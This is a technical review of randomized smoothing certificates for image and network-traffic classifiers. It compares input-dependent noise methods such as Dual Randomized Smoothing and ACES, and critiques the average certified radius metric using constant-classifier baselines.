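Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image by gradient ascent. Starting from the σ used in training, they estimate the certified radius from a few noisy copies of the image, move σ in the direction that increases it, and repeat. CERTIFY then runs with the final σ. They acknowledge that the resulting certificate isn't valid on its own, and they add a memory to fix this.

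The memory stores every image the system has seen, with its label and certified region. If a new image falls inside a stored region but would get a different label, the system gives it the stored label and trims its region to fit inside the old one. If the new image lies outside a stored region but its own region overlaps that one and the labels differ, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap. As a result, certified regions with different labels never overlap.

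In their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different labels, so the memory never changed a radius. This is weak evidence that the unrepaired certificates were safe, because test photographs lie far apart, whereas an attacker creates an image close to the original. The memory also makes the answer depend on the order of the inputs. If the altered image arrives first, the system stores its label and may assign that label to the original too.

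The reported gains are large at medium radii. For Gaussian-trained networks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises from 40.1% to 47.8% at radius 0.5 and from 29.2% to 38.3% at 0.75, while accuracy at radius zero falls from 79.9% to 77.2%. These figures still don't come from one system, because Alfarra and colleagues report the best result at each radius. For their method, they take the best over several training noise levels and several numbers of gradient steps, but for the baseline they vary only the noise level. The CIFAR-10 baseline also stops at σ = 0.50, so its certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is zero, compared with 1.2% for the new method. Sun and colleagues report 6.0% at that radius for plain Gaussian training at σ = 1.0.

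*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that earlier methods that vary σ by input lack formal guarantees. It develops a valid certificate for input-dependent σ, but only when σ changes slowly, in percentage terms, as the input moves. This restriction becomes tighter as the input dimension grows.

The geometry of Gaussian noise helps explain this. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has length 27.7, and its length rarely differs from that by more than 1. At σ = 0.55, the typical length is about 30.5. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, so we can infer almost nothing about the votes at one noise level from the votes at the other. Súkeník and colleagues test one design on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It eases some of the problems of a fixed σ, but they conclude that it needs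 further improvement.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses a few fixed noise levels and a single diffusion model for all of them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes this system as a cascade that always chooses the largest σ that can certify the image. This is often not the σ with the largest radius. An image whose top class gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.13, even if σ = 0.5 would have given it 1.2.

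### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev let σ differ between inputs as long as it stays constant around each one. Their theorem concerns an image x₀ and a rule σ(x) that assigns a noise level to every input. Suppose that the rule gives the same σ to all inputs within a distance R_σ of x₀, and that the smoothed classifier with this σ has a certified radius R_c at x₀. Then the prediction of the whole system stays the same for every change smaller than

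min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof has two steps. Any input closer to x₀ than R_σ gets the same σ as x₀, so the same smoothed classifier applies to both. If the input is also closer than R_c, the ordinary certificate guarantees the same label. How the rule chooses σ farther away doesn't matter. Sun, Mao and Vechev attribute this freedom to a proof based on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change, instead of the Neyman–Pearson argument. However, the freedom comes from σ being constant near x₀, since the original theorem applies wherever σ is constant, regardless of how it is proved. They have also formalized their proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

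It remains to show that σ is constant around a given image. Their solution is to treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and apply randomized smoothing to that too:

1. A second network, the variance estimator, looks at many noisy copies of the image and votes for one of the candidate noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. CERTIFY returns the winning σ and the radius R_σ within which this choice can't change.
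2. The classifier looks at noisy copies made with the chosen σ. CERTIFY returns a label and the radius R_c.
3. The smaller of the two radii is the certified radius of the system.

The variance estimator uses its own fixed noise level, which is at least as large as the largest candidate so that the maximum radius the estimator can certify doesn't limit the final radius. In the main experiments this level is 1.0. Suppose that 90% of the estimator's votes go to σ = 0.5 and that the classifier then labels 99% of the copies "cat". The radius is about 1.28 for the estimator and 1.16 for the classifier, and the image gets the smaller of the two, 1.16. If only 70% of the estimator's votes had gone to σ = 0.5, the image would get 0.52, even if the classifier labeled every copy "cat".

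Either certificate can be false, so each gets a failure probability of α/2. The chance that at least one fails is then at most α, even if the failures are related. Splitting α reduces the radius only slightly. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 at 99% of the votes, and from 0.2409 to 0.2401 at 60%.

To train the estimator, Sun, Mao and Vechev compute each training image's radius at every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies, and discard images that get no radius at any σ. They convert the radii to target probabilities proportional to exp(radius), so that a mistake counts more when it would reduce the radius more. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets targets of about 14%, 71% and 14%, because a wrong choice would leave it with no certificate. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal. A second loss term penalizes different choices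 of σ for noisy copies of the same image, which increases R_σ.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies takes 22.58 seconds on average, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The cascade takes 20.21 seconds on average, but up to 42.21 seconds for images that go through all three noise levels. The 60% increase doesn't include training. For ImageNet, computing the radii of the training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

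### Gains and losses by radius

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 results. The first five rows use the same denoiser and classifier without further training. The best-σ row shows the highest of the three entries above it. The last two rows each use components fine-tuned for that row's method.

| Certified accuracy (%) | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
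| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Best-σ curve | 86.6 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

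Sun, Mao and Vechev report relative improvements over the cascade of 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. The first two are gains of 6.1 and 5.7 percentage points. The cascade is better by 6.0 points at radius zero.

Dual Randomized Smoothing compares less favourably with a fixed σ. Without fine-tuning, it is below the best-σ curve at every radius in the table, and below the single σ = 0.5 model at every radius that model can certify. Fine-tuning narrows the gap, but the σ = 0.5 model, which was not fine-tuned, still leads at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. With 10,000 copies, that model can't certify radii above 1.60, and Dual Randomized Smoothing leads only beyond that point. So the abstract is right that a fixed σ can't provide strong performance at both small and large radii, but Dual Randomized Smoothing covers both by giving up some certified accuracy at the radii in between.

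The pattern is the same on ImageNet, with candidate noise levels σ = 0.5 and 1.0. The fine-tuned Dual Randomized Smoothing system beats the cascade by 4.8 points at radius 0.5, 7.0 at radius 1.0 and 2.8 at radius 1.5. The fixed σ = 0.5 model beats both, with certified accuracies of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at these radii, compared with 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% for Dual Randomized Smoothing. At radius 2.0, the cascade has 25.2% and Dual Randomized Smoothing only 17.0%, because the cascade tries σ = 1.0 first and keeps nearly every certificate that this noise level can give. Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies an image at radius 2.0 only if at least 97.7% of the estimator's votes also agree on σ = 1.0.

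Certified accuracy also depends on which noise levels the estimator can choose from. Adding σ = 0.75 to the usual three lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every radius, for example from 41.3% to 35.0% at radius 0.5. Sun, Mao and Vechev suggest that with four levels, it is harder for the estimator to choose the right one and to choose consistently. The extra level could not have lowered a best-σ curve, because that curve doesn't depend on an estimator's choices.

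Using only σ = 0.25 and 0.5 gives better results at small radii. Compared with the fixed σ = 0.5 model, this version gains 4.9 points at radius zero but loses 1.0 to 2.7 points at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for someone who doesn't need radii above 1.5.

### Routing between a plain and a certified network

Certified routing can also choose between a smoothed classifier and an ordinary network that is more accurate but offers no guarantee. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a system, ACES, three years before Dual Randomized Smoothing. ACES sends images that look easy to certify to the smoothed classifier and the rest to the ordinary network.

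The selection rule in ACES uses entropy, a measure of how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the labels. If the entropy of the smoothed classifier's base network on a noisy copy of the image is below a threshold θ, the copy counts as a vote for the smoothed classifier. CERTIFY runs once on this selection and once on the label, each with a failure probability of α/2, and the image gets the smaller of the two radii. If the votes clearly favour the plain network, ACES returns that network's label with a radius of zero. If the votes don't clearly favour either option, ACES returns a label only when both networks give the same label.

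Changing θ moves the system along the trade-off between accuracy and robustness without any retraining. These are the ImageNet results of Horváth and colleagues at σ = 0.5:

| Threshold θ | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified at 0.25 (%) | Certified at 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain network only) | 83.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 33.6 | 28.2 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 48.4 | 39.2 |
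| 1.0 (smoothed classifier only) | 57.2 | 51.6 | 42.2 |

Each row describes one working system, so the same system achieves both the 80.0% accuracy and the 28.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 raises ordinary accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 3.0 points. However, the figures drop sharply between the first two columns. At θ = 0.1, 46.4% of the images are classified correctly but are not certified even at radius 0.25, mostly because the plain network classified them. These images may have no more protection than an undefended classifier would give them.

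Reporting only the best result for each radius hides the purpose of ACES, which is to divide images between a smoothed classifier and a plain network. In their ImageNet comparison, Carlini and colleagues list ACES at radius 1.0 with a certified accuracy of 42.2% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. These figures are for θ = 1.0, where every image goes to the smoothed classifier.

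## Computing the average certified radius and seeing what it weighs

A certified accuracy curve gives a method one score at each radius, so when two methods' curves cross, their ranking depends on the radius chosen. The average certified radius (ACR) reduces the curve to one number, the mean certified radius over the test set, with zero for every image that the classifier mislabels or abstains on.

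### A single number for crossing curves

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), short for "maximizing the certified radius", introduced the average certified radius and a training method designed to increase it. The training loss has two terms. The first is the usual classification loss, which applies to every training image. The second penalizes small certified radii and applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly.

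Zhai and colleagues observed that two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius, so they reported the ACR alongside the curve. Their own results show the difficulty. Here they compare MACER with a model by Salman and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in percent:

| Radius r | MACER | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 46 |
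| 0.5 | 53 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 46 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 29 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 12 | 23 |
| ACR | 0.726 | 0.709 |

MACER is 16 points ahead at radius zero and 11 points behind at 1.75. Its ACR is about 2% higher, which doesn't show either gap.

Zhai and colleagues also used ACR to choose the baseline for MACER. Salman and colleagues had released hundreds of models, and Zhai and colleagues took the one with the highest ACR at each σ. At σ = 0.5 that model has only 50% accuracy at radius zero, while another network by Salman and colleagues, trained against weaker attacks, reaches 64%, so someone concerned with small radii would have chosen a different baseline.

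In the same year, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, studied the same problem for ordinary networks under attack and recommended the opposite remedy, publishing the whole curve. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons, adversarial training had the lowest error of four robust training methods when an attacker could change each colour value by up to one step on the 0–255 scale, but the highest when the limit was eight steps. They also proved that for any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second.

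Papers on randomized smoothing were already better than most at reporting results over a range of attack sizes, because CERTIFY returns a radius for every image and plotting the curve requires no further certification. Risse and colleagues found that twelve of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one attack size. Five examined a wide range of sizes, and three of those five were about randomized smoothing.

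The ACR became popular anyway. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that proposed a customized base model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of them reported the ACR, and seven of those eight did not have the highest certified accuracy at every radius.

### The area under the curve

Let R_i be the radius that counts for image i, so that it is zero if the label is wrong or missing. With n test images,

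ACR = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n.

As Zhai and colleagues note, this equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. To see why, take a test set with a single image of radius R. Its curve has height 1 from zero to R and height 0 beyond, so the area is R. The curve for n images is the average of n such curves, and its area is therefore the average of the n radii. In symbols, with C(r) for certified accuracy at radius r and 1[…] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

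ACR = (1/n) Σ R_i = (1/n) Σ ∫ 1[R_i ≥ r] dr = ∫ C(r) dr,

where the integrals run from zero to infinity.

We can check this with the ten invented images from earlier. The eight radii that count, 1.91, 1.91, 1.30, 0.90, 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, add up to 7.27, and dividing by ten gives an ACR of 0.727. The certified accuracy curve has height 0.8 up to radius 0.10, then 0.7 up to 0.20, 0.6 up to 0.35, 0.5 up to 0.60, 0.4 up to 0.90, 0.3 up to 1.30 and 0.2 up to 1.91. The seven strips under it have areas of 0.080, 0.070, 0.090, 0.125, 0.120, 0.120 and 0.122, which also add up to 0.727. Wrongly including the mislabelled cat would raise the ACR to 0.887.

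The identity also holds approximately on published tables. If straight lines join the printed points, the area under the Gaussian training curve of Sun and colleagues at σ = 0.5 is 0.558 up to radius 1.75. Certified accuracy at that radius is 4.8%, so the strip from 1.75 to the ceiling at 1.91 can add at most 0.007. The reported ACR is 0.562. For their own method, the area up to 1.75 is 0.730, the last strip can add at most 0.036, and the reported ACR is 0.760.

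This check can also recover information missing from the table. In the second case, the missing 0.030 of area has to come from a strip 0.16 wide, so the curve must average about 19% there. The curve is at 23% where the strip begins, so most of the images that reach 1.75 must also get close to the ceiling. An ACR outside the possible range, by more than rounding and the straight lines can explain, suggests an error in the table or different settings for the two figures.

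### Equal weight for every radius

Because the ACR is an area, it weights all radii equally. Raising certified accuracy by one percentage point across radii 0 to 0.1 adds 0.001 to the ACR, and so does raising it by one point across radii 1.7 to 1.8. One could instead multiply C(r) by a weight w(r) before integrating, with large weights at the radii that matter for a given application. The ACR uses w(r) = 1 everywhere, and Zhai and colleagues give no reason for that choice.

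The ACR weights all radii equally, as if the size of the attack were equally likely to be anything between zero and the ceiling. Under that assumption, the ACR divided by the ceiling is the chance that a random test image has a certificate covering the attack. At σ = 0.5, this chance is 29% for Gaussian training and 40% for the method of Sun and colleagues. Few real threats are like this, because an attacker usually has some limit, such as keeping the change invisible to a person, and makes the attack as large as that limit allows.

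Splitting the two areas by radius shows where the difference comes from:

| Radii | Gaussian training | Sun and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.273 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.172 | 0.222 | +0.050 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.081 | 0.170 | +0.089 |
| 1.5 to the ceiling | 0.022 | 0.095 | +0.073 |
| Total (ACR) | 0.562 | 0.760 | +0.198 |

About four fifths of the gain comes from radii above 1.0. Gaussian training has the larger area up to a radius of 0.5, even though its ACR is a quarter lower. A reader who sees only the ACRs will assume that the second method is much better against small changes too.

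Plotting a curve doesn't require deciding how much each radius matters, but choosing between two curves that cross does. Risse and colleagues argue that we still need a way to judge which changes are small, especially where curves intersect. They found that standard attack sizes had become established without stated reasons, and they looked for a scale in the data. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two from different classes are 3.61 apart.

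A change of 3.61 turns one of these images into the other, which has a different correct label, so this distance limits how large a certified radius anyone should want. If the classifier labels both images correctly, their certified regions cannot overlap, so their radii can add up to at most 3.61. The maximum radius at σ = 1.0 is 3.81, and the ACR gives the last part of that radius the same weight as the rest. An image from this pair could reach the maximum only if the classifier got the other one wrong. Most images have no such close neighbour, so the example concerns the largest radii.

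### The gain in radius per vote

Each radius is computed from p_A, the accuracy under noise, so the ACR is also an average over the distribution of p_A. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* writes this average as an integral over p_A that starts at 0.5, because lower values give no radius. According to the paper, the distribution depends on the model and the dataset and does not seem to follow any well-known type.

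How much does an image contribute if its p_A improves a little? Write z for Φ⁻¹(p), so that p = Φ(z) and the radius is σz. The slope of Φ is the normal density φ, the height of the bell curve. A small step in z therefore changes p by φ(z) times the step, and turning this around gives the gain in radius per unit of p:

dR/dp = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The bell curve is highest in the middle and very low in the tails, so the gain is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

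| Accuracy under noise p_A | Certified radius | Gain in radius per unit of p_A |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 37.5σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 2,526σ |

One extra correct vote in every 10,000 adds 0.00025σ to the certified radius of an image whose share of correct votes is 0.5, and about 0.03σ if the share is 0.999.

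Sun and colleagues base one of their main objections on this slope. They state that it exceeds 1,000σ as p_A approaches 1 and is "close to 0" as p_A approaches 0.5. The formula's slope does pass 1,000σ, at a p_A of about 0.9997, but at 0.5 it is 2.5σ. That looks like zero on a plot whose axis runs into the thousands, yet it is enough to make the radius grow at moderate vote shares. Sampling does create a narrow flat band, because with 100,000 copies an image needs about 50.5% of the votes before CERTIFY returns any radius. Just above that band, the slope is again about 2.5σ. The error hardly affects their argument that an improvement on an easy input can count over 1,000 times as much as the same improvement on a hard one, since the slopes at 0.9999 and 0.5 do differ by a factor of about 1,000.

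The same slope links the ACR to the share of images above each level of p_A. Changing the variable in the area integral from r to p gives

ACR = ∫ (share of images with p_A ≥ p) × σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) dp,

with p running from 0.5 to 1. Equal weights on the radius scale are thus very unequal weights on the probability scale. With 100,000 copies, levels of p_A between 0.5 and 0.9 make up about a third of the distance to the ceiling. The other two thirds lie above 0.9, and levels above 0.99 alone account for 39%.

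The steep slope had caused a practical problem for Zhai and colleagues. Maximizing the radius directly makes the training signal explode when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so MACER stops penalizing an image once its radius reaches a cap. With their usual setting the cap is 4σ, just above the 3.81σ that 100,000 copies can certify. The cap keeps training stable, but training still rewards enlarging an easy image's radius until it reaches the cap. When they lowered the cap, certified accuracy at large radii fell.

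### One easy image against one hard image

Sun and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with two images. When the first image's p_A rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the formula gives an increase in radius from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, a gain of 0.76σ. The second image starts with a p_A of zero, meaning that no noisy copy gets the correct label. To add as much to the ACR, its p_A has to reach 0.78, where Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.76.

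Real certificates give slightly lower figures. When CERTIFY uses 100,000 copies, the first image's radius rises from 2.29σ to 3.00σ, and the second image needs about 0.77 of the votes to match that gain of 0.71σ. Sun and colleagues use 0.76, for which their conference poster lists a radius of 0.69 at σ = 1. The first image gained 900 votes out of 100,000 and the second about 77,000, of which the first 50,000 added nothing to its radius.

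This equal credit looks less absurd on the certified accuracy curve than it does if the goal is to get noisy copies right. At σ = 0.5, the first change extends a certificate from 1.15 to 1.50, and the second creates one with a radius of about 0.35, so each adds one image to the curve over a stretch of about 0.35. Only the second change helps against an attacker who can move an image by 0.25, because the first image was already safe at that distance, but if the attacker can reach 1.4, only the first change helps. Anyone who considers the second change more valuable is therefore giving small radii more weight.

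### Distance as the natural unit

A defender of the ACR can reply that the slope depends on the unit. Attacks and certificates are both measured in distance, and in that unit an extra 0.1 of radius adds the same amount to the total whether the image had 0.1 before or 1.5.

Theory supports the choice of this unit. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result, by Salman and colleagues among others, that moving an image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability by at most d/σ. This limit is the same at every starting probability, but the change it allows in the probability itself varies greatly. At σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.25 can lower p_A from 0.999 to 0.995, from 0.99 to 0.966, or from 0.70 to 0.51. These worst-case drops are 0.4, 2.4 and 19 percentage points, but each reduces the certified radius by the same 0.25, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1 and small changes in probability there correspond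 to large changes in radius.

Cohen and colleagues show that when the base classifier has two labels and a flat boundary between them, the certified radius equals the true distance from the image to the boundary. Training that pushes the boundary 0.1 farther away then adds 0.1 to the radius, however close the boundary was at the start. It would be strange to call this improvement a thousand times larger for one image than for another because the first image's vote share moved less.

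Improvement can also be measured by the share of errors removed instead of the gain in correct votes. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 but removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. By this measure, the ACR gives more weight to improvements on images with lower p_A. Cutting the errors to a tenth adds 1.64σ to the radius of an image that starts at 0.5, 1.04σ at 0.9, 0.76σ at 0.99 and 0.63σ at 0.999.

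Sun and colleagues concede that although easy inputs contribute more to the ACR, their p_A is not necessarily easier to increase. Raising p_A by the last tenth of a percentage point on one image may take as much training as raising it by the first twenty points on another, and this can't be determined from any formula for the radius. They hypothesize that concentrating on easy inputs raises the ACR, and they test this by training networks that way.

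So the slope on its own is weak evidence against the ACR. The complaint that the ACR ignores inputs below one half also applies to certified accuracy. If the correct class goes from 10% to 49% of the votes on an image, the image still has no certificate, and neither figure changes.

The remaining objection is that the ACR lets larger radii on some images offset lost certificates on others, at a rate that no user has chosen. At σ = 0.5, an image with a p_A of 0.6 has a radius of only 0.13. If a classifier stops classifying three such images correctly but raises p_A on another image from 0.99 to 0.999, its ACR barely changes. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns certain difficult faces. A larger safety margin on everyone else's photographs doesn't help the people with those faces. The defence from distance explains why a unit of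 radius is a sensible measure for one image, but it doesn't justify adding up units across images and radii.

### Averaging over correct inputs only

Some papers also average the radius over correctly classified images alone. This sounds like a small change to the definition, but it removes the only penalty for mistakes. The two averages are related by

ACR = (share of images that count as correct) × (average radius of those images).

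In the example with ten images, the second average is 7.27 divided by 8, or 0.91. Suppose the classifier now mislabels the bird, which had a radius of 0.10. The ACR falls from 0.727 to 0.717, as it should, but the average over correct images rises to 7.17 divided by 7, or 1.02. Mislabeling any image whose radius is below the average over correct images raises that average.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, report both averages for CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise at seven levels. They also list the accuracy on the worst and best of the ten classes. The fourth column below is the ratio of the two averages.

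| σ | ACR | Average over correct images | Implied share correct | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% |

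The average radius over correctly classified images rises at every step, from 0.34 to 1.80, while accuracy falls to below 20%. The ACR peaks at about 0.5 and then falls, because the growing number of misclassified images, which count as zero, outweighs the larger radii.

Even the rise in the third column comes more from σ than from the networks, because the formula multiplies each image's vote margin by σ. Divided by σ, the average over correct images drops from 2.8 at σ = 0.12 to 1.6 at σ = 0.50 and 0.6 at σ = 3.00, so the margins on the images that remain correct shrink as σ grows.

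Mohapatra and colleagues use the last two columns to show that heavy noise does not hurt all classes equally. They explain that smoothing can shrink the region of inputs that belongs to a class, and that training with noise does not necessarily undo this. The ACR includes the lost accuracy but doesn't show how unevenly the loss is spread across classes. Between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, the ACR falls from 0.51 to 0.50, which is within the variation they report between runs, while accuracy on the worst class falls from 42.4% to 20.8%.

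## What a constant classifier and a change of sample count do to the rankings

The average certified radius lets large certified radii on some images make up for missing certificates on others. A constant classifier, which always returns the same label, is the extreme case. On CIFAR-10, one that always returns "cat" gets a tenth of the test images right. No change to an image can alter its answer, so all its certificates are true.

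### An average with no upper limit

Sun and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies per image. Take a test set with K classes and a classifier that always returns the most common label. At least one image in K has that label, since the classes can't all have less than an equal share. For these images all N copies get the correct label, so CERTIFY returns the ceiling radius. The other images count as zero. Therefore

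ACR ≥ σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) / K,

with equality when all classes are equally common. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

To exceed a target average M, it is enough that Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) is greater than MK/σ. Applying Φ to both sides and taking logarithms turns this into (ln α)/N > ln Φ(MK/σ). Both logarithms are negative, so the condition on N is

N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

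The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down. With α = 0.001, the printed formula gives N = 2 for every target, but two unanimous votes yield a lower bound of only 0.03, so CERTIFY would abstain. The theorem is correct, though its qualifier "with confidence at least 1 − α" is unnecessary because a constant classifier's votes never vary.

The number of copies required is another matter. This table gives it for ten balanced classes and α = 0.001:

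| Target ACR | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 million | 1,109 | 62 |
| 0.844 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 570,000 | 393 |
| 1.0 | 9 × 10²³ | 24 million | 1,109 |

The middle row is the highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, reached by their method at σ = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues measured 15 seconds for 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, reaching an ACR of 1.0 at σ = 1 would take about four trillion years per image, so nobody will inflate an ACR this way.

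### Raising σ instead

The table also shows that raising σ for a constant classifier is a much easier way to get a high ACR. The classifier's radius is proportional to σ, and more noise doesn't reduce its accuracy. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies, its ACR on CIFAR-10 is 0.381σ. At σ = 2.25 that is 0.858, which already exceeds 0.844.

If each method were reported at the σ that gives its highest ACR, the constant classifier would win. Comparing methods only at equal σ prevents this. At σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the constant classifier scores 0.095, 0.191 and 0.381, while Gaussian training, the weakest method in the table of Sun and colleagues, scores 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534. ACR comparisons therefore need a fixed σ, a restriction that the best-σ curve was meant to remove.

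Comparing ACRs at equal σ is reliable only while σ is moderate. The ACR of Mohapatra and colleagues' Gaussian-trained networks falls as σ increases past 1.0, while the constant classifier's keeps rising. At σ = 1.5, the constant classifier scores 0.57 and the trained network 0.44. Even with 10,000 noisy copies of each input, the constant classifier would score 0.48.

The problem is serious for datasets with few classes. On ImageNet, however, which has 1,000 balanced classes, the constant classifier's ACR is only 0.0038σ, so σ would have to be about 280 to match 1.071, the best ACR that Sun and colleagues list for that dataset.

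### The same classifier on a certified accuracy curve

Certified accuracy has a weakness of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, the constant classifier keeps 10% at every radius up to its ceiling, 3.81σ. Here it is next to two of the methods in Sun and colleagues' table at σ = 1.0, in percent:

| Radius | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 51.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
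| Sun and colleagues | 42.0 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Constant classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The certified accuracy of Gaussian training falls below that of the constant classifier at a radius of about 1.7. Comparing methods at equal σ doesn't prevent this, because all three rows already have the same σ. At σ = 0.5, the crossing occurs just below radius 1.5.

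Improvements below this floor are hard to value. The fine-tuned Dual Randomized Smoothing system, for example, is below it at radius 1.75 and beyond. The system still has some use at those radii, because it can tell a cat from a truck and its few certified images may come from several classes. But certified accuracy doesn't measure this, and someone who picks the model with the highest score at radius 2.5 would choose the constant classifier over both Gaussian training and this system.

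A constant classifier is easy to spot on the certified accuracy curve if the curve starts at radius zero. The failed networks in Salman and colleagues' appendix, for example, appear as flat lines. But an ACR of 0.381 at σ = 1.0 could come from either a constant classifier or an ordinary network with modest radii on half of the images.

### When one class dominates

A constant classifier that always predicts the most common class certifies that class's share q of the test inputs at every radius up to the ceiling, so its ACR is q times the ceiling. The theorem's 1/K is the best case for the metric, because q equals 1/K only if all classes are equally common and is larger otherwise.

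A constant classifier can score much higher in network intrusion detection. If 95% of the connections in a test set were harmless, a detector that calls everything harmless would have 95% certified accuracy at every radius up to the ceiling, and its ACR would be 95% of the highest value any classifier could have. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a certification framework for traffic analysis, names evasion and false alarms as the two main challenges for such systems. The constant detector would raise no false alarms, but every attack would evade it without modification.

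*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* avoids most of this by certifying 40 connections per class, except for one rare class with eight, and averaging the class scores with equal weight. This lowers the floor to 1/K for K classes, which is 33% on its three-class dataset, HIKARI-2021, and 25% on its four-class dataset, CIC-IDS-2018. Equal weights give the lowest possible floor, since any other weighting gives some class a weight above 1/K.

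The paper defends certified accuracy by noting that a classifier predicting the majority class can't score high unless it is also correct and certified. On unbalanced data, though, such a classifier is correct and certified most of the time, so the protection comes from the balanced test set rather than the metric alone. The paper's separate scores for malicious classes also help. On CIC-IDS-2018, one of its models averages 82% on these classes and 76% overall, whereas a detector that always predicts "harmless" would score 0% and 25%.

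The floor helps to interpret results even when classes are balanced. In one experiment, the paper applies a language model trained on one dataset to connections from another, in both directions, using three classes. Certified accuracy is 33.3% both times, and the model never abstains. The paper calls this the random baseline. But if the model guessed at random on every noisy copy, its votes would split three ways and CERTIFY would abstain. A model that gave every connection the same label would score exactly one third without abstaining. A model that gave each connection a stable label unrelated to its true class could also score one third, but it would rarely get exactly 40 out of 120 right in both directions.

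### A ranking that reverses twice

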